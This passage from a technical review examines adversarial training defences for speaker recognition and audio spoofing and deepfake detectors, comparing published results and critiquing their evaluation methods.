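The "Lipschitz regularisation" column reports a method that trains on no altered recordings as such. Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation limits how fast the network's output may change as the input changes. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

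$$\max\left\{0,\; \frac{\lVert \log p(X) - \log p(\tilde{X}) \rVert_1}{\lVert X - \tilde{X} \rVert_2} - K \right\}.$$

Here $p(X)$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the speakers, $\tilde{X}$ is a nearby recording chosen to change those probabilities as much as possible, and $K$ is the highest rate of change the developer will tolerate. Choosing $\tilde{X}$ requires no speaker labels.

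This network had the best clean accuracy of the four and came second to PGD-10 training against FGSM, but it failed completely against PGD-100. Jati and colleagues used a single iteration to find $\tilde{X}$, so the penalty may have smoothed the network only in the directions that a quick search finds. The network also converged slowly. They trained it for 2,500 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 30 for the other networks.

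### Hybrid adversarial training

The same six researchers then changed the loss that the inner attack raises. PGD normally raises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct speaker. In *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020) argue that this makes training vulnerable to label leaking. The attack computes the perturbation from the correct label, so its pattern can reveal the label. A network can then learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the voice and score well on altered recordings without being robust.

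In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Joshi, Villalba and colleagues trained a network with FGSM at the very large budget of 0.1. The network then identified the right speaker for 96.1% of recordings altered in the same way, but for only 46.4% of clean ones. The researchers describe this result as overfitting to the attack, and label leaking is one possible cause.

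Pal and colleagues therefore add two losses to the cross-entropy. One is called feature scattering and needs no labels. It compares the network's outputs for a whole batch of clean recordings $X_i$ with its outputs for the altered batch $\tilde{X}_j$:

$$D = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \left(1 - \frac{f(X_i)\cdot f(\tilde{X}_j)}{\lVert f(X_i)\rVert\,\lVert f(\tilde{X}_j)\rVert}\right).$$

$T_{ij}$ is the share of clean recording $i$ matched with altered recording $j$, and the shares must account for every recording exactly once. $D$ is the smallest total distance, weighted by these shares, that any matching gives. An attack that raises $D$ pushes the altered batch as a group away from the clean batch, in whatever direction is easiest. The other addition is a Carlini-Wagner margin loss, which compares the output for the correct speaker with the highest output for any other speaker. The attack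 therefore pushes each recording towards that other speaker.

The inner attack takes ten steps to increase the equally weighted sum of the three losses. The network is still trained with cross-entropy on clean and altered recordings. Pal and colleagues kept the earlier study's data, network design and budget. Accuracy is again in percent.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-40 | Carlini-Wagner, 40 steps |
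|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM | 97.6 | 57.0 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| PGD-10 | 97.3 | 88.8 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| Feature scattering alone | 96.1 | 82.9 | 53.2 | 32.5 |
| Hybrid | 97.7 | 90.1 | 78.8 | 78.5 |

The hybrid scored 3.3 points higher than PGD-10 training under PGD-40. Label leaking probably explains little of that gain. Feature scattering cannot leak labels, yet by itself it did far worse than plain PGD-10 training. When Pal and colleagues tried each loss separately, cross-entropy was the most useful. Pairs of losses generally did better than single ones, which fits the researchers' other argument that more varied perturbations expose more of a network's weaknesses. The FGSM row is more suggestive of leaking, or at least of overfitting to one attack, since accuracy drops from 57% under FGSM to under 10% under PGD-40.

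Pal and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, in which training makes the network's gradients uninformative, so that gradient attacks fail although harmful perturbations still exist. If this were happening, perturbations made on a different network might do more damage than a white-box attack. They did much less, and the hybrid network's accuracy was 97.6% under PGD-40 perturbations made on the undefended network. Iterated attacks also did more harm than FGSM, as they should, and accuracy approached zero as the perturbation budget grew. These checks rule out the crudest forms of masking, but not the possibility that a better-tuned attack would do more damage.

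### Why PGD-10 training did so much better the second time

After PGD-10 training, accuracy under attack was 43% in the 2020 study by Jati and colleagues and 75.6% in the one by Pal and colleagues. This difference is far bigger than any between PGD-10 and hybrid training. Jati and colleagues tested with 100-step attacks and Pal and colleagues with 40-step attacks, but both papers also give results for shorter attacks. In a third study, Chen and colleagues used the AudioNet network, for which they cite Jati and colleagues, and the same step size of $\varepsilon/5$.

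| PGD-10 training in | Optimiser and epochs | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 attack | PGD-20 attack | Longest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues | Adam, 30 | 92% | 48% | 45% | 43% (100 steps) |
| Pal and colleagues | SGD with momentum, 200 | 97.3% | 78.2% | 76.6% | 75.6% (40 steps) |
| Chen and colleagues | Adam, 300 | 95.7% | 58.2% | not given | 53.8% (100 steps) |

Attack length accounts for very little of the gap between the first two studies, which is already 30 points at ten attack steps. Lengthening the attack from ten to a hundred steps lowered the accuracy of Jati and colleagues' network by only five points, and Pal and colleagues found their network's accuracy fairly stable over the same range.

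The remaining difference is how long the networks were trained. Jati and colleagues stopped after 30 epochs because accuracy on the training data had levelled off near 100%. Even their undefended network was only 94% accurate on test recordings, whereas Pal and colleagues reached 99.6% with the same design. Pal and colleagues' longer training seems to have helped their network generalise to new recordings, and robustness also has to generalise to recordings outside the training data.

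More epochs alone do not close the gap. Chen and colleagues trained for ten times as long as Jati and colleagues and gained about ten points under PGD-10, but remained 20 points behind Pal and colleagues. The remaining difference in the published recipes is the optimiser and its learning rate. Jati and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter, at a rate of 0.001. Pal and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and cut the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 after 60 epochs and to 0.001 after 90. This difference is the most likely cause of the gap, but this is a guess because nobody in these three studies changed the optimiser while holding everything else fixed.

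If the guess is right, the choice of training schedule matters several times as much as the hybrid loss. Either way, a new defence needs to be compared with a PGD-10 baseline trained on the same schedule, not with a robust accuracy taken from another paper. Pal and colleagues made that comparison, but they report a single figure for each model, whereas Jati and colleagues averaged ten runs, so some of the 3.3-point difference could be due to chance.

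All three sets of results may also be too high. Chen and colleagues reduced the attack step from $\varepsilon/5$ to $\varepsilon/40$ on 1,000 of their test recordings. The smaller step searches a promising region more steadily, whereas the larger one tends to jump back and forth across it. With 100 of the smaller steps, the accuracy of their PGD-10-trained network fell to 47.0%.

### Perturbations unlike those in training

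PGD-10 training helped against several attack algorithms that it had not used. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the trained network kept 85.6% accuracy against FakeBob, the score-based attack from the previous section, and 86.7% against SirenAttack, another black-box attack, while the undefended network had less than 1% against either. The experiments support only a narrower version of the common objection that the defender has to know the attack in advance. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) prefer other defences for this reason in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, arguing that nobody can know which algorithm an attacker will choose.

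The developer does need to anticipate the kind and size of the change. Chen and colleagues also ran Kenansville, an attack that degrades the recording by signal processing and does not use gradients. It reduced the accuracy of both the undefended and the PGD-trained network to 0.03%. Its changes are much larger, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 9 dB. Training on Kenansville recordings did not improve robustness against the attack, and it made accuracy on clean speech considerably worse.

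Joshi and colleagues varied the budget. They started with a residual network pretrained on 6,114 speakers from VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrity interviews, adapted it to 40 LibriSpeech speakers, and then trained it adversarially. Their iterative test attack was PGD without a random start.

| Training | Attack with ε = 0.0001 | Attack with ε = 0.001 | Attack with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 83.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
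| PGD, ε = 0.0001 | 97.5% | 55.9% | 0.8% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 96.7% | 90.3% | 19.8% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 71.1% | 66.9% | 39.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 97.5% | 80.9% | 7.2% |

Each network protects well up to about the budget it was trained with and poorly beyond it. Raising the training budget to 0.01 gave limited protection at that level and worsened performance on weaker perturbations and clean speech. PGD training with a budget above 0.01 did not converge. Drawing the budget at random between 0 and 0.01 for each update gave 39.4% against the strongest of these attacks, about the same as training at 0.01 throughout.

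One-step training was far more useful here than in either of the 2020 studies. Any of three differences might explain this: the perturbation budget was half as large, the network had been pretrained on thousands of speakers, and it had to distinguish only 40 speakers.

### From naming a speaker to checking a claim

Jati, Pal, Chen, Joshi and their colleagues all tested adversarial training on closed-set identification, in which a network chooses among the speakers in its training data. Its accuracy is the share of recordings it assigns to the right speaker. A speaker verifier instead compares a similarity score with a threshold, usually for a speaker who was not in the training data.

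Jati and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that developers usually train verifiers as classifiers too. The developers then discard the final classification layer and use an earlier layer's output as the embedding. A more robust classifier might therefore yield a more robust embedding, but Jati's and Pal's groups both leave testing this to future work.

A made-up example shows why it may not follow. Suppose a network represents speakers A and B by directions 90 degrees apart and assigns a recording to the nearer one. An attacker alters A's recording so that its embedding turns 40 degrees towards B. It is now 40 degrees from A and 50 from B, so the classifier still labels it A, and the attack counts as a failure in the experiment. A verifier with B enrolled computes the cosine of 50 degrees, which is 0.64. With a threshold of 0.53, it accepts the recording as B's. To prevent this, the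 embedding must not move far, but cross-entropy training only requires it to stay on the right side of the boundaries between training speakers.

The attacker's aim differs as well. Wu and colleagues write the attack on a verifier as

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \leq \varepsilon}\; k\,S\big(g(X_e),\, g(X_t+\delta)\big),$$

where $g$ computes embeddings, $S$ is the similarity score, $X_e$ is the enrolment recording and $X_t$ the test recording. The factor $k$ is 1 in a nontarget trial, where the attacker wants a false acceptance, and −1 in a target trial, where the attacker wants the verifier to reject the real customer. In the identification studies, by contrast, the attacks were untargeted, and an attack succeeded if the network named anyone except the true speaker. With 251 speakers there are 250 ways to succeed, while an impostor at a bank has to match one particular customer. In this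 respect the identification tests are harder on the defence than verification would be, so their accuracies cannot serve even as a lower or upper bound on a verifier's robustness.

Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that verification is, on balance, more fragile than identification. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a perturbation of one ten-thousandth of full scale, the iterated attack left undefended identification at 83.4% accuracy. A perturbation of the same size raised the EER of an undefended verifier from 2.20% to 48.89%. One-step FGSM raised it to 18.73% but left identification accuracy at 96.9%. Some of the contrast comes from the data, because the identification task had 40 speakers reading audiobooks and the verification task had about 37,000 trials from celebrity interviews. Joshi and colleagues did not run adversarial training on the verifier. They tested only the defences that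 had done best on identification, to limit the computation required. A verification attack has to target each pair of enrolment and test recordings, whereas an identification attack needs one perturbation per test recording.

### The verifier trained in 2019, and those since

The earlier study *Adversarial regularization for end-to-end robust speaker verification* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2019) did train a verifier on adversarial examples and report its EER. It used an end-to-end system, which learns the verification decision itself, and TIMIT, a small corpus of read sentences. The study added a second loss to the ordinary one as a regulariser, a term that discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely. It tried two versions of this loss, one based on FGSM examples and the other on local distributional smoothness. Local distributional smoothness, which needs no labels,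 like Lipschitz regularisation, finds the small perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities and penalises that change.

| Regulariser | Relative fall in EER, original test set | Relative fall in EER, altered test set |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.89% | 30.11% |
| Local distributional smoothness | 5.54% | 22.12% |

These are relative changes. If a verifier had an EER of 40% under attack, a 30% fall would bring it to 28%, which is still far too high for a bank. The improvement on unaltered speech is unusual, and a regulariser is most likely to produce one when the training set is small, as TIMIT is. The study is weak evidence of security. Jati and colleagues point out that it used only one attack algorithm, FGSM, and perturbed spectral features rather than waveforms. A stronger attack might well have erased the gain, since models trained with FGSM had 0% accuracy against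 PGD-100 in one later study and less than 10% against PGD-40 in another.

Developers have since moved to larger networks. ECAPA-TDNN is a convolutional design now common in research, and other verifiers build on WavLM, a large network that learned general features of speech from unlabelled audio. Very few papers from 2025 and 2026, if any, adversarially train either kind of verifier and report its EER under attack. Papers also use "adversarial training" to mean the domain-adversarial method described earlier, so searching for the phrase is an unreliable way to find relevant work. *Adapting End-to-End Neural Speaker Verification to New Languages and Recording Conditions* (2018), for example, has "adversarial training" in its full title but uses gradient reversal to make embeddings work across languages.

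Modern verifiers need some defence. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) gives the EERs, in percent, of four unprotected networks under a white-box attack that repeats FGSM with momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.

| Attack steps | ECAPA-TDNN | CAM++ | ResNet | SimAM-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
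| 5 | 12.90 | 11.00 | 9.50 | 7.55 |
| 10 | 26.70 | 23.80 | 21.90 | 17.75 |
| 50 | 69.35 | 65.20 | 69.95 | 57.45 |
| 200 | 81.20 | 80.35 | 86.65 | 79.40 |

SimAM-ResNet has the lowest clean EER of the verifiers, but under attack its EER is about as high as the others'. The number of steps matters much more here than it did for the small PGD-trained classifier of 2020. A developer who trained one of these verifiers with ten inner steps would be preparing it for an attack that raises the EER to around 25%, while an attacker who takes more steps can raise it to 80%. Fewer, larger steps might narrow that gap, but each extra inner step requires another pass through a network much bigger than the 2020 classifier.

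The defence in that paper cleans the input and leaves the verifier unchanged. *MDD* (2025) similarly puts a diffusion-based detector in front of an ECAPA-TDNN verifier, and Wang and colleagues, who built the AdvSV 2.0 recordings, also use detection against their attacks. The preference predates these papers, as Wu and colleagues' 2023 review of defences cites three studies that adversarially train speaker models and eight that detect altered recordings. A developer can add purification or detection to a system already in use without changing the verifier. Adversarial training requires retraining the verifier, and Joshi and colleagues name the extra training time as an obstacle for very large speaker networks.

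## Adversarial training of the spoofing detector

In one respect, a spoofing detector is easier to train adversarially than a speaker verifier. It has only two classes, live and spoofed, and developers train it on the same decision it makes in use. It does not compare the recording with an enrolled voice, so one perturbation per recording is enough.

The evidence a spoofing detector relies on is harder to protect than the evidence used in speaker verification. A speaker's voice shapes the whole recording, whereas a good synthetic recording may differ from a live one only by faint artefacts in a few frequency bands or short stretches of time. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes, which can include these artefacts.

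Suppose a detector relies on one feature, which is 0 in live speech and $d$ in spoofed speech, and an attacker can change it by up to $\varepsilon$. If the attacker alters only spoofed speech, they can lower its feature to $d-\varepsilon$, and a threshold can still separate the classes as long as $d > \varepsilon$. If the attacker also alters live speech, they can raise its feature to $\varepsilon$, so separation requires $d > 2\varepsilon$. With $d = 0.015$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the detector can resist the first attack but not the second.

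Impostors want the detector to accept fake speech, so they usually have no reason to alter live speech. Most of the experiments below nevertheless perturb both kinds of speech. This makes training harder than necessary and can force the detector to stop relying on artefacts that an impostor could not have hidden.

Papers often conflate two purposes of adversarially training a detector, robustness and generalisation. A robust detector still rejects a spoof after an attacker has altered it. A detector that generalises rejects unaltered spoofs from generators (speech synthesis or voice conversion systems) not in its training data. Only tests under attack measure robustness, so a lower clean EER on new generators is not evidence of it.

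### PGD training on spectral features

The four researchers who attacked the 2019 detectors later defended them in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020). They used two convolutional networks, a squeeze-excitation residual network (SENet) and a larger one modelled on the VGG image classifier. Both took the log-power spectrum of a recording's first 600 frames as input. The data came from the ASVspoof 2019 logical-access task.

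The researchers first trained each network on unaltered recordings, then continued with the min-max objective from the previous section. For each batch, they altered the recordings with ten PGD steps of size 0.5, within a budget of $\varepsilon = 5$, and updated the network on the altered recordings with the correct labels. The published algorithm uses only altered recordings in this second phase, although the paper's discussion describes a mixture of clean and altered ones.

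They also tried three smoothing filters, which require no training. A mean filter replaces each value in the spectrum with the average of the values around it. A median filter uses the middle value instead, and a Gaussian filter uses an average that gives nearer values more weight. Smoothing blurs the perturbation, whose pattern depends on exact individual values. The table gives the percentage of recordings that each network classified correctly.

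| Test recordings | SENet, ordinary training | VGG, ordinary training | SENet, PGD training | VGG, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.97 | 99.99 | 99.75 | 99.99 |
| Altered | 48.32 | 37.06 | 92.40 | 98.60 |
| Altered, then median filter | 82.00 | 92.72 | 93.74 | 98.96 |
| Altered, then mean filter | 82.39 | 93.95 | 93.76 | 99.24 |
| Altered, then Gaussian filter | 78.93 | 84.39 | 83.72 | 87.22 |

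PGD training almost restored VGG's original accuracy and did not reduce its accuracy on unaltered speech. The mean filter alone did nearly as well for VGG, but the researchers assumed that the attacker did not know about the filter. They also did not report accuracy on unaltered recordings after filtering, so the filters may reduce it.

These figures probably overstate the defence, partly because Wu and colleagues tested on the development set, whose spoofs come from the same generators as the training spoofs. They chose it so that training and test data would be similar, and left spoofs from other generators to future work. The experiment therefore doesn't measure whether the robustness generalises to unfamiliar spoofs.

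Accuracy is also a poor measure for these data, which contain about nine spoofs for every live recording. A detector that labeled every recording as spoofed would be right about 90% of the time. SENet's 92.4% accuracy under attack could mean that it misclassified about 8% of the altered spoofs and no live speech, or about three quarters of the altered live speech and no spoofs. An EER would have distinguished between these cases.

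The test attack was the same one used in training, and it was probably weak. The published algorithm keeps a PGD step only if it lowers the loss for the wrong label. After a rejected step, the recording and its gradient are unchanged, so every later step is identical and is also rejected. Undefended SENet still classified 48% of the altered recordings correctly. In the 2019 experiments, PGD with the same budget and five random starts raised a similar detector's EER to 87%.

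The large perturbation budget adds to the doubt. On a natural-log spectrum, it allows power to change by a factor of up to 148, which should be enough to erase most traces of synthesis. The detector's 98.6% accuracy under attack is more likely due to a poor search for adversarial examples than to robustness against every such change.

### Choosing which attack to train on

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (Kawa, Plata and Syga, 2022) trains a deepfake detector on several attacks at once and reports EERs. Such a detector makes the same two-class decision as a spoofing detector but is not paired with a speaker verifier. The paper combines three collections of fake speech, including the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake data, which cover more than 100 generation methods in total. Each method contributed about 500 recordings to training and 50 to the test, so this test too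 uses generation methods seen in training.

The researchers attacked three detectors by altering their input waveforms. LCNN and SpecRNet are small, with about 467,000 and 278,000 parameters, while RawNet3, which they adapted from speaker recognition, has 15.5 million. They used FGSM, a ten-step PGD that limits the perturbation's total energy, and FAB (fast adaptive boundary), which searches for a small perturbation that just crosses the decision boundary. They ran each attack at three strengths. Based on ratings of altered samples by ten volunteers, they set the weakest strength so that the distortion was imperceptible. At the two stronger levels, a listener could hear slight noise.

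The clean EERs were between 1.8% and 2.6%. At the strongest setting, PGD raised them to 97.9% for LCNN, 99.1% for SpecRNet and 55.0% for RawNet3. RawNet3 was not always the most robust, since FAB degraded it more than the other two. The figures under attack include altered live recordings as well as altered fakes.

Kawa, Plata and Syga then adversarially trained only LCNN. Adversarial training from scratch did not converge, so they started from the detector they had already trained and continued for ten epochs. Some attacks leave audible noise that a network quickly learns to detect, and further training on them is wasted. The method therefore picks the attack for each update at random, giving higher probability to attacks on which the detector's loss is high.

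The probabilities form a list $w_0, \dots, w_N$, where $w_0$ is the probability of using unaltered recordings and the others belong to the $N$ attacks. After an update with option $i$, the method blends the loss into that option's weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{5}\min(\text{loss}_i,\,1) + \tfrac{4}{5}\,w_i.$$

It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and averages them with a fixed list in which unaltered recordings have a share of one third and the attacks divide the rest equally:

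$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{1}{2}\,r_k.$$

Suppose there are three attacks, each with a probability of 22.2%. If the detector's loss on one of them is 0.9, that attack's probability rises to 26.9%, and if the loss is 0.1, the probability falls to 21.2%. Because of the fixed list, at least one update in six, on average, uses unaltered recordings, however high the losses on the attacks are.

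When Kawa, Plata and Syga removed both safeguards, the gradual blending and the fixed list, the method did worse than picking attacks at random. Losses are high early in training, so one or two attacks quickly dominated the selection. With blending but no fixed list, the method was only slightly better than random choice. The full version, with both, performed best of the four.

The table shows LCNN's EERs in percent, averaged over the three strengths of each attack, except in the last two rows, where they are averaged over all nine settings.

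| Test | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| FGSM | 76.3 | 10.7 |
| PGD | 96.7 | 15.4 |
| FAB | 63.1 | 11.1 |
| Perturbations made on SpecRNet | 20.0 | 13.1 |
| Perturbations made on RawNet3 | 5.7 | 9.6 |

The white-box EER fell from 78.7% to 12.5% on average, a much larger improvement than anyone has shown for a speaker verifier. Kawa, Plata and Syga call the new clean EER of 8.8% satisfactory, although it is almost four times the original. Perturbations made on RawNet3 hardly affected the original LCNN, so the trained LCNN's higher EER against them (last row) reflects its higher EER on clean audio. Adversarial training could therefore increase errors for an operator whose attackers have no access to the model.

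The defence also weakened as PGD grew stronger. The EER rose from 12.5% at the lowest of the three strengths to 18.7% at the highest, with ten steps each time. The experiments did not include attacks with more than ten steps or attack algorithms from outside the three families.

### Perturbing only the high frequencies

Perturbing only part of the spectrum during training can preserve more artefacts. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, call their version frequency-selective adversarial training (F-SAT). They removed the low frequencies from test recordings and found that a RawNet3 detector kept working until the cut-off reached about 4 kHz for live speech and 6 kHz for fakes. The detector therefore depended heavily on high frequencies, where people hear little of the content of speech and an attacker can make changes unnoticed. Filtering out these frequencies would stop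 the attacker but also remove much of the evidence, so F-SAT keeps them and trains the detector to withstand changes there.

One update of F-SAT works as follows.

1. A short-time Fourier transform splits the recording into short frames and computes the magnitude $X_\rho$ and phase $X_\phi$ at each frequency.
2. A mask $D$, with ones between 4 and 8 kHz and zeros elsewhere, marks the magnitudes that may change.
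3. Two PGD steps of 0.002 look for a perturbation $\delta$ of those magnitudes that raises the detector's loss, within a budget of 0.005.
4. The inverse transform turns the altered spectrum, $X' = (X_\rho + D\delta)\,e^{jX_\phi}$, back into a waveform, using the original phase.
5. The network trains on both versions of the recording, with the loss $L_{\text{clean}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{robust}}$.

The mask applies to rows of the spectrum. For example, at 16,000 samples per second with a 512-point transform, row $r$ is at $r \times 31.25$ Hz, so a mask from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz would cover rows 128 to 256. Every search ends with a waveform, so the detector trains on actual audio.

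Zhang and colleagues trained on 1.3 million recordings and tested on fakes from seven sources absent from the training data. They combined F-SAT with random augmentation, which applies ordinary distortions such as noise, filters and clipping. The next table compares frequency ranges for the training perturbations. All the networks used augmentation, and the numbers are the percentages of live and fake recordings that each network classified correctly. The attacks altered spectral magnitudes in two steps, and the accuracies under attack are averages over four frequency ranges.

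| Adversarial training | Live, unaltered | Fake, unaltered | Live, attacked | Fake, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 94.7 | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| On the waveform | 94.7 | 82.5 | 66.5 | 15.2 |
| On 0–8 kHz magnitudes | 97.7 | 81.8 | 97.0 | 75.1 |
| On 2–8 kHz magnitudes | 98.3 | 89.6 | 97.9 | 75.4 |
| On 4–8 kHz magnitudes | 97.5 | 96.4 | 93.3 | 91.5 |
| On 6–8 kHz magnitudes | 97.1 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 89.6 |

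The second row is odd because adversarial training on the waveform made the detector much worse at recognising attacked fakes. This also happened under waveform attacks, where its accuracy on fakes was 12.4%, compared with 66.1% without adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that perturbing the waveform disrupts too many useful features at once. But Kawa, Plata and Syga perturbed waveforms too, and their detector became much more robust. Since the detector got worse against the very attack it was trained on, the result looks more like a failed training run than a general property of waveforms, so it is a poor baseline for F-SAT.

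A detector trained on all frequencies from 0 to 8 kHz is a fairer comparison, because only the mask differs. Limiting the band to 4–8 kHz raised accuracy on unaltered fakes from 81.8% to 96.4% and on attacked fakes from 75.1% to 91.5%. Some of this gain may come from a shift in the decision threshold, since the full-band detector classified too many recordings as live. Under waveform attacks, the average of live and fake accuracy was almost the same for the two detectors, 88.7% and 89.1%. These accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, and EERs would have shown how much of the difference remains with each detector at its best threshold.

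The attacks in that comparison were also mild. Each took two steps of $0.0004$ with a budget of $0.001$, so an attack starting from the unaltered input could use at most 80% of the budget. Two of the four frequency ranges in the average, 4–8 and 6–8 kHz, lie entirely inside the band that F-SAT trains on. Zhang and colleagues report less favourable results for longer attacks and separate ranges in an appendix.

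| Attack | Augmentation only: live | Augmentation only: fake | With F-SAT: live | With F-SAT: fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 94.7 | 97.5 | 96.4 |
| Waveform, 2 steps | 74.7 | 66.1 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| Waveform, 5 steps | 34.4 | 42.4 | 66.7 | 80.9 |
| 4–8 kHz, 5 steps | 35.4 | 36.3 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| 2–8 kHz, 5 steps | 12.9 | 22.9 | 83.5 | 82.6 |
| 0–8 kHz, 2 steps | 38.5 | 42.9 | 87.0 | 86.3 |
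| 0–8 kHz, 5 steps | 7.5 | 14.9 | 63.8 | 69.4 |

The detector held up very well against a five-step attack confined to its training band. When the attacker could also change lower frequencies, the detector accepted 30.6% of the altered fakes, compared with under 4% of the unaltered ones. That is far better than the 85% it would have accepted without F-SAT, but three extra attack steps doubled the number of fakes it accepted.

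The longest attack in these tests used five steps, while some of the speaker experiments used 100. A second random start changed the accuracies by about a percentage point or less. The budgets were also small. The waveform budget was 0.0001, a twentieth of the 0.002 that is common in attacks on speaker models, and the altered recordings had a signal-to-noise ratio of 58 dB. The results therefore support F-SAT against very faint perturbations, but provide little evidence about louder ones, such as those with a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB.

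Perturbations from an entirely different model did little harm even without F-SAT. With augmentation alone, the detector still recognised about 92% of fakes perturbed in the waveform and at least 84% of those perturbed in the spectrum. F-SAT raised both figures to about 96%. In this case, augmentation with ordinary distortions provided most of the protection against an attacker without access to the model.

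Training took eight days on an A100 GPU with F-SAT, four and a half with ordinary adversarial training, and two with no adversarial training. The researchers describe their results as the first for robust training in fake-audio detection, but Wu and colleagues had trained spoofing detectors on PGD examples five years earlier.

### Perturbing the upper mel bands

The most recent variant applies the perturbation to the features that the detector takes as input. In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built their detector on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper converts a recording into a log-mel spectrogram with 80 frequency bins, and its encoder turns this into features. They froze the encoder's parameters and trained the decoder to output "genuine" or "spoofing". They also added a module that compresses the features to several sizes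 and combines the most useful versions for each recording.

Their training method, mel-band adversarial perturbation (Mel-BAP), has the same structure as F-SAT. For a spectrogram $M$ with time frames $t$ and mel bins $f$, the mask is

$$D_{t,f} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 60 \leq f \leq 80,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the altered input is $M' = M + D \odot \delta$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Five PGD steps of 0.002 search for the $\delta$ that most raises the loss within $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so the steps can just reach the edge of the budget. The network then trains on $M$ and $M'$ with equal weight. Mel bins are wider at high frequencies, and the top quarter of them covers roughly 4–8 kHz, the band that Zhang and colleagues chose.

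Perturbing the spectrogram directly saves computation because it avoids reconstructing a waveform and recomputing its features. The perturbed spectrogram may not correspond to any sound. This matters little in training data, but it makes results harder to interpret when the test attacks also perturb the spectrogram.

Cui and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the mask and puts the whole perturbation below 4 kHz, where the detector has had no adversarial training. The table gives EERs in percent for the plain Whisper detector and the full system, on fakes from commercial services absent from the training data.

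| Attack | Budget | Plain detector | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| PGD | 0.002 | 11.42 | 3.81 |
| Carlini-Wagner, total change | 2.0 | 15.85 | 5.24 |
| PGD below 4 kHz only | 0.005 | 22.10 | 7.93 |

The researchers conclude from the last row that the system has learned a generally robust representation. That row counts against the simplest worry, that the defence works only inside the trained band. But an attacker who could perturb the whole spectrum with the same budget would be at least as strong as one who avoids the top quarter, and the table has no row for that attacker at 0.005. All the PGD budgets are also at most half the training budget, and the researchers don't give the number of attack steps.

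The table also can't show how much of the robustness comes from the adversarial training, because the full system combines the compression module with Mel-BAP. Cui and colleagues didn't attack a version trained on the full band. Their comparison of frequency bands used unaltered recordings, so it is evidence about generalisation.

### Adversarial examples and new generators

That comparison used the plain Whisper detector with the same budget and number of steps for each band. On unaltered recordings, with fakes from the unfamiliar commercial services, the EER was 1.19% without adversarial training. It was 1.15% with perturbations across the full band, 1.28% with perturbations below 4 kHz and 0.91% with perturbations above 4 kHz. Perturbing the high frequencies lowered the error by about a quarter, while perturbing the full band made almost no difference.

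A plausible explanation is that high-frequency artefacts are specific to particular generators, so a detector that has to work when they change may learn to use evidence that other generators also leave. The effect is small, though, and each figure comes from a single training run. With tens of thousands of test recordings, the chance selection of recordings is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.91% and 1.15%, but variation between training runs might.

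The number of attack steps had a similarly small effect. With a larger version of Whisper, the clean EER was 0.95% without perturbations, 1.02% with one PGD step, 0.87% with five and 0.86% with ten. Five steps lengthened training by about 115% and ten by about 220%. If the aim is only to detect new generators, most of that extra computation is hard to justify.

The F-SAT experiments also measured how well the detector handles new generators, because the test fakes came from seven unfamiliar sources. The original RawNet3 detector recognised 75.9% of them when unaltered. Random augmentation raised this to 94.7%, and F-SAT added another 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues' headline comparison is with the original detector, so the improvement they attribute to robust training came mostly from ordinary noise and filters.

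Cui and colleagues found the opposite about augmentation. When they trained on random noise, speed changes and volume changes instead of Mel-BAP, the clean EER rose from 1.19% to 2.33%. The EER on recordings with those distortions also rose, from 3.57% to 4.68%, whereas Mel-BAP lowered it to 2.44%. Training on a distortion normally helps with that distortion, so their augmentation was probably badly tuned, or the fixed encoder left the detector little room to adapt. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, retrained a whole network on a much wider range of distortions. Until someone compares the methods with equally good augmentation, it is uncertain whether adversarial examples improve generalisation more than random distortions do.

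Wang and Hansen (2024), in *Toward Improving Synthetic Audio Spoofing Detection Robustness via Meta-learning and Disentangled Training*, use adversarial examples only as extra spoofs. The ASVspoof 2019 logical-access training data contain six kinds of spoof, and 11 of the 13 kinds in the evaluation data are new. A perturbed spoof resembles an additional kind. Wang and Hansen perturb each batch with several PGD steps, then replace the altered live recordings with the originals. The detector therefore never learns to accept altered speech as live, and the live speech in training remains unaltered, as it is in the test.

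Mixing altered and unaltered recordings can cause trouble in batch normalisation, a layer found in many networks. It rescales each internal value $a$ using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that value over the batch:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

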